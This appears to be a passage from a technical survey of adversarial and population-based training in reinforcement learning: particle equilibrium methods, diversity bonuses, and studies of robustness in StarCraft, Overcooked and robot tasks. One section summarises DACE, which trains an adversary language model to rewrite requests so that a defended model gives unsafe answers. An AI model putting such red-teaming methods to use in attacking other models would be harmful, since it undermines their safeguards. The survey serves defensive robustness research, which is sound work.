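In ADR each particle makes one proposal per round, and in RAP each adversary appears in an equal share of the episodes. If several particles bunch together, the agent faces their shared attack more often than it should. Wang and Chizat point out that a method with equal, fixed probabilities generally can't reach the exact equilibrium, because the probability at each position has to be a multiple of 1/n. With five winds, the most even split between north and south is three to two, and the agent's worst-case cost was then 1.44 instead of 1.

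Weighted-particle methods solve this by changing each particle's probability qⱼ as well as its position. In the basic version, with step sizes η and σ, the adversaries follow

qⱼ ← qⱼ exp(ηcⱼ)/Z and φⱼ ← φⱼ + σ∇cⱼ,

where cⱼ is the average cost that adversary j imposes on the agent's current mixed strategy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent's particles do the same with the signs reversed.

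For the winds 1, 1 and −1, the agent's best reply to equal probabilities was θ = −1/3, with costs of 0.44, 0.44 and 1.78. With η = 0.5, one update changes the probabilities from a third each to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.49. The agent's best reply is now θ = −0.013, and its worst-case cost falls from 1.78 to 1.03. The two north winds still coincide, but this no longer matters because together they have about half the probability.

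The update on its own can overshoot. Even if the positions are fixed, the probabilities can circle around the equilibrium without approaching it. Wang and Chizat therefore use an implicit update, in which each player responds to where both players will be after the step. Solving for this update exactly would take a lot of computation, so their practical version takes a trial step, then repeats the step from the original point using the gradients at the trial point. In one of their test games, where each player's equilibrium strategy has two positions with equal probability, the basic version failed to converge and the version with a trial step converged exponentially.

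They prove exponential convergence to the exact mixed equilibrium for the implicit update under these conditions:

- The sets of pure strategies are bounded and have no edges, like the angles on a circle.
- The payoff is smooth, with second derivatives that don't change abruptly.
- The equilibrium is unique and uses finitely many positions for each player.
- At the equilibrium, every other position is strictly worse for the player, and the payoff curves in every direction around the positions in use.
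- The particles start close enough to the equilibrium, and the step sizes are small.

Neural network adversaries violate several of these conditions. Reordering or rescaling hidden units can leave a network's behaviour unchanged, so an equilibrium over network weights is normally not unique and the payoff doesn't curve in every direction. Physical parameters come closer to meeting the conditions, but their ranges are bounded, and in the wind example the equilibrium lies at the bounds.

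To get close enough to start, Wang and Chizat suggest sampling many particles and at first adjusting only their probabilities. For an error of about ε, this can take on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ particles, where d is the number of parameters. With ε = 0.1, that is 100 particles for two parameters and ten billion for ten parameters.

Their experiments also show that particles can merge without harm. In a random game with one parameter per player, they used 15 particles on each side, and these gathered at three positions. The equilibrium strategy needed only three positions, so keeping all 15 particles apart would have prevented the method from reaching it.

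García Trillos and García Trillos (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics*, use a similar update for classification and regression. The adversary makes several movable copies of each data point, and the probabilities of the copies add up to that of the original. Its objective includes a penalty for moving them, such as one proportional to the squared distance. The learner has its own weighted particles, such as the hidden units of a network. They prove that with many particles and long training, the two sides approach an approximate equilibrium under regularity assumptions that include bounded risks and gradients that change gradually. Their results concern supervised learning, so they don't cover an adversary whose actions affect later states.

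Changing the probabilities can correct the proportions of attacks in a population, but it can't add a missing attack. If all three winds blow from the north, each affects the agent equally, so the probabilities don't change. The population still needs different starting points, noise, repulsion or a quickly adapting agent to find the south wind.

### Repulsion between networks that behave alike

Repulsion is meant to help particles find missing attacks, but Liu and colleagues' version depends on the distance between network weights. The two networks with swapped hidden units were 5.1 apart by this measure, although their outputs were identical. Unless h is much larger than the squared distance of 26, such networks count as almost unrelated in the Stein update, which barely pushes them apart.

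Strong repulsion tends to move particles in directions that don't affect their behaviour. Suppose an adversary's force is the product uv of two weights, and the most harmful force is 1. The networks (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both produce this force, so both get the highest reward. Moving further apart along the curve uv = 1 leaves their reward unchanged, while moving off the curve lowers it. If the repulsion has strength 0.1 and the reward has a curvature of 4 across the curve, the particles move only 0.1/4 = 0.025 off the curve, but they keep moving along it until the repulsion fades.

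Langevin noise has the same bias, because it spreads particles furthest in directions where the return is flat. Some of these directions may lead to distinct attacks that are equally harmful, but in a neural network many of them only rearrange or rescale the weights without changing the attack.

Repulsion could be more useful when applied to physical parameters, because a change in friction or mass usually changes the environment for the agent. ADR instead applies repulsion to the weights of the networks that propose the parameters, so two particles with very different weights can still propose the same friction.

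## Rewarding adversaries for behaving differently

Pushing network weights apart can leave the adversaries' behaviour unchanged, so other methods reward differences in behaviour directly. The adversaries then maximise

harm to the agent + α × difference in behaviour,

where harm is the negative of the agent's return and the weight α sets how much harm they will give up to be different. The difference can be a score for the whole population, such as the determinant, or the distance between one adversary and its own past. Training again with α = 0 shows how different the adversaries would have become anyway.

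### Whom to attack and when

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, trained teams of agents for StarCraft II battles. In their method, ROMANCE, an adversary chooses at each step whether to attack one of the team's units, and it can attack only four to eight times per battle, depending on the scenario. For that step, the attacked unit must take the action that its own network rates lowest. The adversaries can therefore differ only in which units they attack and when.

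ROMANCE measures the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the n adversaries' choices in the same state s:

(1/n) Σⱼ KL(vⱼ(·|s) ‖ v̄(·|s)).

Here vⱼ(·|s) gives the probability that adversary j picks each unit or no unit, and v̄ is the average over all n adversaries. As with visitation distributions, the score runs from 0 to log n.

The method averages this score only over attack points, the states in which at least one adversary strikes. Suppose there are 60 recorded states, and one adversary strikes in eight of them and another in eight others. The divergence is log 2, or 0.69, in those 16 states and 0 in the other 44. Adversaries with few attacks do nothing for most of a battle, so averaging over all 60 states would lower the score to 0.18.

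This measure is sensitive to timing. Two adversaries that disable the same unit one step apart count as completely different at both attack points, although the team probably needs the same response to both.

A second regulariser keeps each adversary from using up its attacks at the start of the battle. It penalises the adversary for departing from a reference policy that rarely attacks.

ROMANCE also keeps an archive of adversaries from earlier in training:

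1. Select n adversaries from the archive, favouring those that lower the team's return most.
2. Train the adversaries and the team in turn, holding the other side fixed.
3. Compare each new adversary with the most similar one in the archive. If their distance exceeds a threshold, add the new one. Otherwise keep one of the two at random.
4. If the archive is over its maximum size, delete the oldest adversary.

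The archive stops the team from forgetting how to resist old attacks. It also rejects near-duplicates, which gives ROMANCE a second mechanism for keeping its adversaries diverse.

### ROMANCE with and without its diversity term

Yuan and colleagues compared ROMANCE with four other ways of training a team, using five random seeds in each of six scenarios. The table gives the mean win rate over the scenarios.

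| Team trained with | No attack | Random attacks | New ROMANCE adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| Random attacks | 96% | 76% | 53% |
| One adversary | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| RAP | 94% | 80% | 70% |
| ROMANCE | 96% | 83% | 83% |

The adversaries in the last column come from extra runs of ROMANCE. No team had trained against them, but the ROMANCE team had trained against others produced by the same algorithm, which gave it an advantage. It did significantly better than the RAP team in four of the six scenarios against these adversaries, but in only one against random attacks, which favour neither method.

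In one scenario, Yuan and colleagues also tested the teams against more attacks than they had faced in training. With 14 attacks instead of eight, the ROMANCE team still won 42% of its battles, compared with 19% for the team trained against one adversary and 14% for the RAP team. The RAP team won more often than the single-adversary team at eight attacks, by 64% to 56%, but its lead shrank to 34% against 32% at eleven attacks and disappeared at twelve.

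Comparing ROMANCE with RAP doesn't isolate the effect of the diversity term, because ROMANCE also has the archive, the selection by strength and the penalty on early attacks. The ablation changes only α, the weight on the diversity term. Yuan and colleagues report it for one scenario, where the team did worse with α at 0 or 0.01 than with larger values, and results were similar across the larger values. Every run kept the archive, so the ablation measures what the term adds to a method that already rejects duplicates.

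Yuan and colleagues also tested a population whose members differed only in their random starting weights. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing whether separately initialised adversaries end up behaving alike. In a t-SNE plot for a battle with three marines on each side, most of these adversaries gathered in a few areas, while those from ROMANCE spread widely. The randomly initialised population also did less harm than ROMANCE's, but more than a single adversary trained in alternation with the team.

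This suggests that random starts produce less variety than ROMANCE does, though they may still produce some, since adversaries gathered in three areas could be using three distinct attacks. The plot shows only one small scenario. It also includes no repeated samples from a single adversary, so readers can't tell how far apart identical adversaries would appear.

### Entropy in a single adversary

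A method can also reward a single adversary for being unpredictable, without comparing it with others. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with ATSA, in which the adversary falsifies a team's observations. The adversary's "director" decides how the agents' choices of action should change, and its "generator" produces false observations meant to cause those changes. The director minimises the team's expected reward and maximises the entropy of its own policy.

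If two wrong actions do about equal harm, the entropy term rewards the director for using both, whereas an ordinary adversary might use only one. Zhou and colleagues say this reward leads to diverse adversarial behaviours.

The entropy here is that of the director's choice in each state, rather than that of the distribution over whole adversaries, as in the particle methods. This difference matters when an attack takes many steps. Suppose the director can lure a unit left or right, and picks a side at random at every step. If one wrong step at a critical moment is enough, each attack occurs in half of the episodes. But if the unit has to go the same way for ten steps, an attack occurs in only one episode in 512. A well-trained director can do better when the unit's position shows which way it went first, because the director can then keep luring it that way.

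Zhou and colleagues prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum of the entropy-regularised problem. They report that ATSA outperformed existing methods in StarCraft II and simulated driving, and that its teams still performed well without disturbances. They compared whole systems, so the advantage could come from the generator as much as from the entropy. Setting the entropy's weight to zero and leaving the rest of ATSA unchanged would test the entropy's effect directly. Even then, a change in the result might not be due to diversity, since entropy also helps the adversary explore and may make it stronger.

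### Moving away from past behaviour

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, come closer to a clean ablation, but they attacked frozen agents and did not train any to resist. Their method, IMAP, trains an adversary that slightly alters what a robot observes, and adds one of four bonuses to its objective. The divergence bonus is

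average over visited states of KL(π(·|s) ‖ m(·|s)),

where π is the adversary's current policy and m is a "mimic" network that imitates the average of its earlier policies. The adversary earns this bonus by falsifying observations in ways it did not use before. There is no second adversary, so any variety appears over the course of training.

The policy-coverage bonus depends on visits instead. It rewards the adversary for bringing about states that were rare under all its versions so far.

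Zheng and colleagues gave SA-RL, an earlier attack, the same reward and the same limit on how far it could alter observations, so it serves as the version without a bonus. The table shows the attacked agents' mean return, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. In the last row's tasks, the agent earns a reward only on completion.

| Task | No bonus | Divergence | Policy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
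| Hopper | 1,306 | 1,452 | 1,149 |
| Walker | 2,850 | 2,826 | 2,513 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,462 | 2,720 | 2,427 |
| Ant | 1,544 | 1,539 | 1,520 |
| Nine tasks with sparse rewards | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

On average, the divergence bonus did not make the attack stronger. Compared with no bonus, it lowered the return of seven of the 22 frozen agents in the first four rows, raised it for eleven and left it unchanged for four. The headline result, that IMAP beat SA-RL against 15 of the 22, uses the best of the four bonuses for each agent. Policy coverage did better than no bonus in every row, although by very little on Half-Cheetah and Ant.

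This may be because the two bonuses compare different things. The divergence bonus rewards an adversary for falsifying observations in a new way even if the agent doesn't react, whereas policy coverage rewards it only if the robot ends up somewhere new.

Zheng and colleagues also found that different bonuses exposed different weaknesses. A third bonus, for risk, rewards the adversary for driving the robot towards a chosen bad state, by default its starting position. Against an Ant agent trained with a defence called ATLA-SA, the risk bonus lowered the return to 2,611, compared with 3,125 without a bonus. Against a Walker agent trained with the same defence, the policy coverage bonus was the most effective, lowering the return to 2,868, compared with 3,508 without a bonus. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend trying all the bonuses on an agent. Adversaries used for training could also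 each be given a different objective, so that their variety would not depend only on random starts.

### Self-sabotage in cooperative games

A reward for difference can fail badly in a cooperative game. Both players receive the same reward, so a player that lowers its partner's return also lowers its own. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage. The players in its experiments are training partners, so the results may not carry over to adversaries that disturb a robot.

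In a game like the one they use as an example, an agent chooses A or B while its partner chooses C, D or E. Both players earn 1 for A with C or B with D, 0 for A with D or B with C, and −1 whenever the partner plays E. An adversarial partner always plays E, so the agent learns nothing, because neither of its actions helps.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the partner to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best reply to at least one policy the agent might have. This rules out E, which is never a best reply. If the agent always plays A, the adversarial partner now plays D, the best reply to B. The agent can do better by playing B more often. It ends up choosing A and B with equal probability, which earns 0.5 on average against any rational partner.

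This requirement changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because the most harmful adversary is already a best response to the agent it faces. The requirement would therefore not have removed the impossible landings in Active Domain Randomization, where the engine was too weak for any agent to land safely.

Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) enforces the requirement by never letting the partner train on the adversarial objective. The partner learns only to earn as much as it can with a "manipulator", a temporary player that takes the agent's place. The manipulator pursues the adversarial objective by changing what the partner learns. Each update has four steps:

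1. Copy the partner, and let the copy take one or more learning steps with the manipulator.
2. Let the copy play with the agent, and measure the adversarial objective.
3. Change the manipulator in the direction that would have improved this objective, by calculating how its behaviour affected the copy's learning.
4. Let the real partner take one ordinary learning step with the manipulator.

The example game shows why this works. Let p be the probability that the partner plays C instead of D, and m the probability that the manipulator plays A instead of B. The partner's average reward with the manipulator is mp + (1 − m)(1 − p). Its slope in p is 2m − 1, so a step of size 0.1 changes p by 0.1(2m − 1). If the real agent always plays A, its return is p, so the manipulator does more harm by lowering m. When m is below 0.5, the partner learns to play D. The partner can't learn to play E from any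 manipulator, because E always loses 1.

### Low cross-play scores without diversity

Adversarial diversity is an earlier method that trains a set of policies to do well with copies of themselves (self-play) and badly with one another (cross-play). A low cross-play score is meant to show that the policies use incompatible strategies, like drivers who keep to different sides of the road. But a policy can also get a low cross-play score by sabotaging any partner that isn't a copy of itself.

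Lauffer and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The table gives the rewards in a small kitchen. CoMeDi is an earlier attempt to prevent sabotage.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

The cooks trained with the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop their partner from finishing any dishes, so their policies looked very different when judged by the scores alone. The policies trained with RPG worked together perfectly. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen leaves little room for genuine diversity.

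In STORM, where players earn a reward by collecting coins of the same colour, RPG found two strategies, with each policy learning to collect a different colour. When the policies played each other, they started with opposite colours, then adapted and collected a matching coin, which earned them part of the reward.

In the experiments, variety also arose without any diversity objective, but only in some kitchens. In the small kitchen, policies trained only by self-play from different random seeds often converged on one strategy. In two more complicated kitchens, policies from different seeds scored very low when paired with each other (cross-play). Different seeds thus led to incompatible behaviour where the task allowed several solutions, although low cross-play scores may also mean that the policies were brittle.

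Policies from adversarial diversity with RPG cooperated much better with unfamiliar partners, even though each run trained only two policies. They did less well against deliberate attack. In a version of STORM where players can't see each other, one attacker looked for situations in which the agent did badly but another agent did well. The agent trained for diversity earned 0.25 against this attacker, close to the 0.16 earned by an agent trained by self-play and well below the 0.72 earned by an agent trained against a single adversary with RPG.

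### One scenario in each cell

An archive can guarantee variety without a diversity term if the designer divides it into cells in advance. MADRID, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024), uses such an archive to look for weaknesses in a trained football team. A scenario's cell depends partly on the ball's position. The search makes small changes to stored scenarios and measures how much better a reference team does than the trained team in each new scenario. This difference is the trained team's regret. A new scenario replaces the one in its cell only if it has higher regret.

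Scenarios compete only within their own cell, so a very damaging one near the goal can't displace a milder one in midfield. Each cell keeps its strongest scenario, whereas in ROMANCE a weak adversary can replace a stronger one that behaves similarly, because the choice between them is random.

Dividing scenarios into cells by chosen features guarantees variety along those features, but not in other respects. For example, a single bad habit in a defender could produce the best scenario in ten neighbouring cells. The severity bands of Kazari and Dán have the same limitation, since one attack at four strengths can fill all four bands. Some cells may also contain no harmful scenarios. MADRID can ignore these cells because it tests a frozen team, but a method that trained an agent equally on every cell would spend many episodes on them.

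### Coverage in language-model training

Adversarial training of language models uses the same kind of grid. One model, the adversary, rewrites requests to draw an unsafe answer from another model, which learns to refuse. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, sort the adversary's attempts into 120 cells, from 12 categories of risk and 10 styles of attack. The adversary earns a bonus for attempts that make the archive more even:

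bonus = rise in the archive's entropy / largest rise that any single attempt could cause.

If the entropy falls, the bonus is zero. Suppose an archive has three cells with six, three and one entries. Adding an entry to the smallest cell raises the entropy by 0.097, the largest possible increase, and earns a bonus of 1. Adding one to the middle cell raises it by 0.019 and earns 0.19, while adding one to the largest cell lowers it and earns nothing. Without dividing by the largest possible increase, the bonus would shrink towards zero as the archive grew.

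Yu and colleagues compared DACE with MAGIC, an earlier method that has no coverage bonus. Over the last 15 training steps, MAGIC's adversary used 46% of the cells and DACE's used 88%. But the entropies of their distributions over cells were close, at 3.38 and 3.46, equivalent to using 29 and 32 cells equally often. DACE's adversary therefore used many of its cells rarely. It also declares its own cell, while Yu and colleagues had to label MAGIC's attempts afterwards.

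Across six tests with attackers not used in training, the defended models' average rate of unsafe answers was 4 to 11 percentage points lower with DACE than with MAGIC, depending on the model. In longer conversations, attacks on one model still succeeded for 79% of harmful goals with DACE, compared with 85% with MAGIC. The improvement can't be attributed to the coverage bonus alone, because DACE also trains the defended model on old attacks and MAGIC does not. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also describes attacks by risk category and style, but trains several specialised adversaries instead of one that has to cover the whole grid.

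### The price of difference

Adversaries can differ in many ways that do not harm the agent, and these differences are often the easiest to produce. For example, an adversary in ROMANCE can shift an attack by one step, and one in IMAP can falsify an observation that the agent ignores. Yu and colleagues note that a language model rewarded for new wording can paraphrase one strategy indefinitely. They therefore score strategies instead of wording and halve the bonus for unsuccessful attempts, although such attempts can still earn a bonus for falling in a rare cell.

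The reward for difference must also have the right weight. For example, if a wind φ does harm 1 − 4(φ − 0.5)² to a fixed agent, the harm peaks only at φ = 0.5. Two winds that maximise their total harm plus α times the distance between them settle on either side of this peak, at 0.5 ± α/8.

| α | Distance between the winds | Harm done by each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
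| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The measured diversity rises steadily, yet the population never gains a second attack. It only acquires two weaker versions of the same one.

If there is a second peak at −0.5, with the same shape and a maximum harm of 0.9, the best arrangement places one wind near each peak whenever the weight α exceeds 0.1. But if both winds start near 0.5 and follow the gradient, α must exceed 4.1 to push one of them across the valley. A weight that large also drives the winds to their bounds at 1 and −1, where they do no harm. If α then falls to zero, each wind moves to the nearest peak, giving the population two strong attacks. In this example, a weight that starts high and falls works better than any constant one.

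If the measure of diversity is bounded, rewarding it with a constant weight can reduce the adversaries' average harm by only a limited amount. Suppose a population maximises its average harm plus α times the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and H is the harm done by the most harmful possible adversary. A population of n copies of that adversary has zero divergence and scores H, so the best population must score at least H. Its divergence is at most log n, so its average harm is at least H − α log n. For five adversaries and α = 0.1, average harm is therefore at most about 0.16 below H. Whether that is a large reduction depends on the scale of the task's returns, so α has to suit that scale. The bound doesn't apply directly to ROMANCE, because its objective combines the divergence with the error in each adversary's value estimates, and α there doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm.

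IMAP can adjust the weight during training. It sets the weight to 1/(1 + λ), starting from λ = 0, and after each update changes λ by

λ ← λ − η(new harm − old harm),

without letting it fall below zero. If the harm drops by 0.2 and η is 5, λ rises to 1 and the weight halves. The adversary then concentrates on harm until its attack improves again.

In one navigation task, the risk bonus interfered with the attack so much that the agent's return was still 0.74, compared with 0.34 under an attack with no bonus. Adjusting the bonus's weight lowered the return to 0.22. In a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, the adjustment weakened the policy-coverage attack, and the agent's return rose from 0.23 to 0.36.

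## Whether diversity is what makes the agent robust

Rewarding adversaries for being different weakens their attacks somewhat, so it is worthwhile only if the differences themselves make the agent more robust. But training against five adversaries instead of one could help the agent for at least three other reasons.

### Four explanations and their predictions

The usual explanation for the agent's robustness is that the five adversaries find different weaknesses and the agent learns to deal with all of them. If this is right, replacing the five with five copies of one of them should remove the benefit, and adding adversaries should stop helping once the population covers every weakness.

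The benefit could also come from having more attempts at finding a damaging attack. If a single adversary has a 30% chance of finding one, at least one of five finds it 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If this explains the benefit, an agent trained against only the most harmful of the five should be at least as robust as one trained against all of them.

When a population of adversaries shares a fixed amount of data, each member also trains on less data and so is weaker than a lone adversary would be. An agent that is still learning to walk may learn more from a push it can withstand. If that explains the population's benefit, a lone adversary trained on a fifth of the data should work as well as five adversaries, and the benefit should disappear if each of the five trains on as much data as a lone adversary would.

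Finally, averaging makes the objective softer. If five adversaries leave the agent with returns of 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000, the agent trains on the average, 2,000, and doesn't have to resist the worst attack at the expense of everything else. This requires adversaries of different strengths but not different kinds, so one attack at five strengths should help as much as five different attacks.

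All four explanations can be true at once, and any of them fits RAP's results on Hopper, where the benefit peaked at three adversaries. Strength explains the ROLAH ablation more easily than variety does, because updating all ten networks in the population removed the advantage even though they were still initialised separately.

### More opponents in two small games

Czempin and Gleave removed the shortage of data by training every network for the same number of steps, so with 80 adversaries the total is 81 times the agent's own training steps. Their adversaries are opponents in a two-player game rather than forces on a robot's body. The n opponents have the same network design and objective, and differ only in their random seed. The method alternates between training the opponents against a fixed agent and training the agent against the fixed opponents.

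They used two zero-sum games:

- In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by tagging each other with a light beam.
- In Simple Push, a defender tries to reach a target and an aggressor tries to keep it away. There is also a decoy, and only the defender knows which landmark is the real target. The agent plays the aggressor.

Attacks on the original version of Simple Push failed, so Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which the players can send each other any of 50 tokens. The tokens have no effect on the game, but an attacker can use them to confuse the agent.

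To measure robustness, they froze each agent after 25 million steps and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps. They counted an agent as more robust if attackers needed more steps to beat it. They trained five agents for each population size and three attackers for each agent. For comparison, they also trained agents by self-play, with no population.

In Laser Tag, new attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat a self-play agent. Agents trained against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents generally took longer to beat as the population grew, and the agent trained against 80 took almost twice as many steps to beat as the self-play agent. The results were noisy, and each increase in population size helped less than the one before. Czempin and Gleave conclude that robustness is correlated with population size, but they give no correlation coefficient.

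The ranking also depends on how long the attackers train. With longer training, the attackers eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against the self-play agents, their average score fell after 20 million steps, so self-play looked more robust by the end of the test. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against a self-play agent is less stable. Their self-play agents ranged from easy to very hard to beat.

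In Simple Push, an attacker earned almost twice the return of the self-play agent's original opponent after training for as long as the agent had. Agents trained against a population were much more robust, but their robustness did not visibly differ between populations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 members. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to Simple Push having only a handful of high-level strategies.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the results with two opponents. Suppose the game has two strategies and each opponent settles on one at random. Two opponents would choose the same strategy half the time, so about half of the agents trained with them should have been easy to attack. A population of 16 would almost never miss a strategy. Perhaps the agent's adaptation made the two opponents differ, as it did with the two winds, or perhaps the second opponent helped for a reason unrelated to variety.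 Five agents per population size are too few to tell.

Czempin and Gleave did not separate population size from diversity, and they did not measure how much the opponents differed. Going from 20 opponents to 80 probably adds variety, but it also gives four times as many chances to find a strong opponent and cuts each one's share of the episodes from 5% to 1.25%. In Laser Tag, larger populations can't have helped by giving each opponent less training data and so making it weaker, because every opponent trained for the full number of steps.

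They also ask whether fewer opponents, trained to be as different as possible, would do as well. Comparing such a population with an ordinary one of the same size would test diversity much more directly.

### Copies in place of distinct partners

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) varied the diversity of a training pool without changing its size, although it studied partners in cooperative games instead of adversaries. A language model described different ways to play, then wrote a short program for each. In the kitchen game Overcooked, the researchers trained a cook with a pool of eight of these partners, made up of copies of one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct ones. They kept the training budget the same and repeated the whole procedure five times for each number of distinct partners.

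They then paired the trained cook with four unfamiliar partners. When the pool had only one or two distinct partners, in every run the cook earned about 0 with at least one of the four. With three or more, its reward with the worst of the four rose to an average of up to 39. Adding the fourth distinct partner raised the average reward over all four by 34%, and further partners added little.

The partners were fixed programs, so they did not become weaker as the pool became more varied. The experiment is therefore good evidence that distinct partners can be more useful than the same number of copies. But a pool with more distinct partners is also more likely to include one that is especially important for training. For example, an agent that has never trained with a partner that only serves soup has little reason to learn to fetch onions. One could check for this by comparing pools of three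 with and without such a partner.

The diversity score comes from the text of the descriptions, and rose from 0 for one partner to 0.51 for four. It may overstate how differently the partners behave, because in Overcooked the programs followed their descriptions in only 63% of episodes, according to a model that judged them.

Teiletche and colleagues also examined how much variety comes from random seeds alone. In one task, two players have to meet at any of four equally good landmarks. The researchers trained five populations of four policies by self-play and counted the landmarks that each population used. The average was 2.8, and in one population all four policies chose the same landmark. They call this mode collapse. However, four policies that each picked a landmark at random would cover

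4 × (1 − 0.75⁴) ≈ 2.7

landmarks on average. The seeds therefore produced about as much variety as independent random choices would. That is what one would expect of policies that train separately, since nothing pushes them together or apart.

The self-play policies in Overcooked were similar to one another. Across 20 of them, about 80% of the recorded actions were fetching onions or putting them in the pot, and almost none were serving soup. Serving is the last step of a long sequence, so the policies may be similar because none had learned to finish the task.

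### A varied pool or one opponent that keeps learning

*StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of opponent for teams in StarCraft II battles. The first was the game's built-in bot. The second was a pool of nine fixed opponents, the bot and eight teams trained with different algorithms, and one was drawn at random for each battle. The third was a single opposing team that kept learning.

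They used two algorithms to train teams against either the bot or the pool, then tested the teams against the bot. In three of four scenarios, the teams trained with the pool learned to win sooner, even though they met the bot in only about one battle in nine. In one of these three, their final win rate was slightly below the 100% reached by the teams trained only against the bot.

The pool included the bot, so this was not a test against an unfamiliar opponent. Variety may explain the faster learning, but the eight algorithms also differ a lot in strength, and easy opponents may have helped the teams early in training.

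In a second test, the researchers trained teams with all eight algorithms and matched them against teams that had trained only with the bot. Training with the pool of nine and training with a single learning opponent both gave higher win rates than training with the bot, and the learning opponent gave slightly higher rates than the pool. A learning opponent changes its tactics over time, so the team meets a sequence of different opponents, much as it would with snapshots. But under the study's general settings, training lasted 10 million steps with a learning opponent and only 2 million with the pool. If those settings applied here, the longer training could account for the difference.

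Li, Zhang and colleagues also plotted the joint actions of the trained teams and found more variety after training with the pool or a learning opponent. This measures diversity in the trained teams, not among their opponents.

### When differences make learning harder

Diversity can also slow learning, though the evidence comes from ensembles of agents that work on the same task and share data, with no adversaries. Lin and colleagues trained a ten-agent ensemble and a single agent on the same amount of data. The ensemble's individual members did worse than the single agent in most of the 55 Atari games and three of the four MuJoCo tasks.

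Their way of finding the cause is a useful model for studying adversaries. They treat a single agent as an ensemble of ten identical members, each of which generates a tenth of the data. Their experiment with two agents, one of which generates 10% of the data, is then an ensemble with nine identical members and one that differs, whereas all ten differ in the ordinary ensemble. The one that differed fell behind by about as much as the members of the ordinary ensemble did, so generating only a small share of the data is enough to explain a member's loss.

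The members of the ordinary ensemble did somewhat better than the odd one out, although their data came from a wider mix of policies and should have been harder to learn from. Lin and colleagues think the wider range of states in the data probably helped. Diversity may therefore have both helped and harmed the same agents, and comparing final scores shows only the net effect.

Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem with six policies in 24,576 parallel simulations. One policy is the leader, and it learns from its own data and from that of five followers. To correct for the followers' different behaviour, it gives each of their actions the weight

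w = leader's probability of the action / follower's probability of the action.

If the two policies are very different, a few actions get nearly all the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls as the weights become more uneven. For four samples, it is 4 when every weight is 1, but only 1.17 when the weights are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

SAPG, an earlier method, doesn't limit how far the followers can drift from the leader. When it trained a simulated hand to turn an object, the effective sample size was 2% of the real one. Shitanda and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the followers close to the leader, which raised the figure to 76% with the weakest penalty they tried and 94% with the strongest. Their full method also rewards policies for being distinguishable from one another, so that they don't all become alike. After 20 billion steps, it did better than SAPG on four of six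 hand tasks and about equally well on the other two. The largest gain was on a task with two arms, where it scored 35.3 and SAPG scored 5.1 (five runs per method).

This mechanism does not apply directly to RAP, whose adversaries don't share data. When adversaries share data, two populations trained on the same total amount of data can have adversaries of very different strength, so a fair comparison has to control for both total data and adversary strength.

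### New attackers for the final test

The choice of attackers in the final test can determine the result of any of these comparisons. An agent may look robust only because the attackers were few or badly tuned. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, examined this problem for attackers that falsify a robot's observations.

In one study, researchers trained agents with six defences and attacked each with 432 versions of one learned attack, each version trained with different settings. For each defence, they listed the 5% of settings (about 22) that did the most harm. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 22 that share four settings, for example, have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so an attacker well tuned for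 one agent may be harmless to another.

They therefore used 2,328 attackers of three types for each agent, while most earlier work used between 30 and 200. The next table gives the lowest return that each type of attack achieved against three of the defences on the Walker robot.

| Defence | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 803 | 401 | 591 | 401 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
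| Advis | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 2,155 |

PA-ATLA trains the agent in alternation with one learned adversary. It would rank far above Advis if SA-RL were the only attack used, but a different attack cuts its return to 1,624.

Neither SA-Reg nor Advis trains an adversary. SA-Reg penalises the agent for changing its behaviour when its observations change slightly. Advis estimates the agent's worst-case return by reweighting ordinary episodes, and it had the highest worst-case return on all three robots. An agent can therefore become robust without varied adversaries, at least against small errors in observations.

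Andam and colleagues also argue against ranking agents by their mean or median return over all attackers. Suppose one agent gets 3,000 against 95 attackers and 0 against five others, while another gets 2,800 against all 100. The first has the higher mean (2,850) but also a weakness that any of the five can exploit. If diverse training mainly protects against rare weaknesses, a mean over attackers will hide most of the benefit.

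They recommend the minimum return and the conditional value at risk, which is the average return against the most damaging fraction α of attackers. For α = 0.01, that is the most damaging 23 of 2,328 attackers. The choice of α can change the ranking. On Walker, Advis ranked above SA-Reg for α up to 0.02 and below it for larger values.

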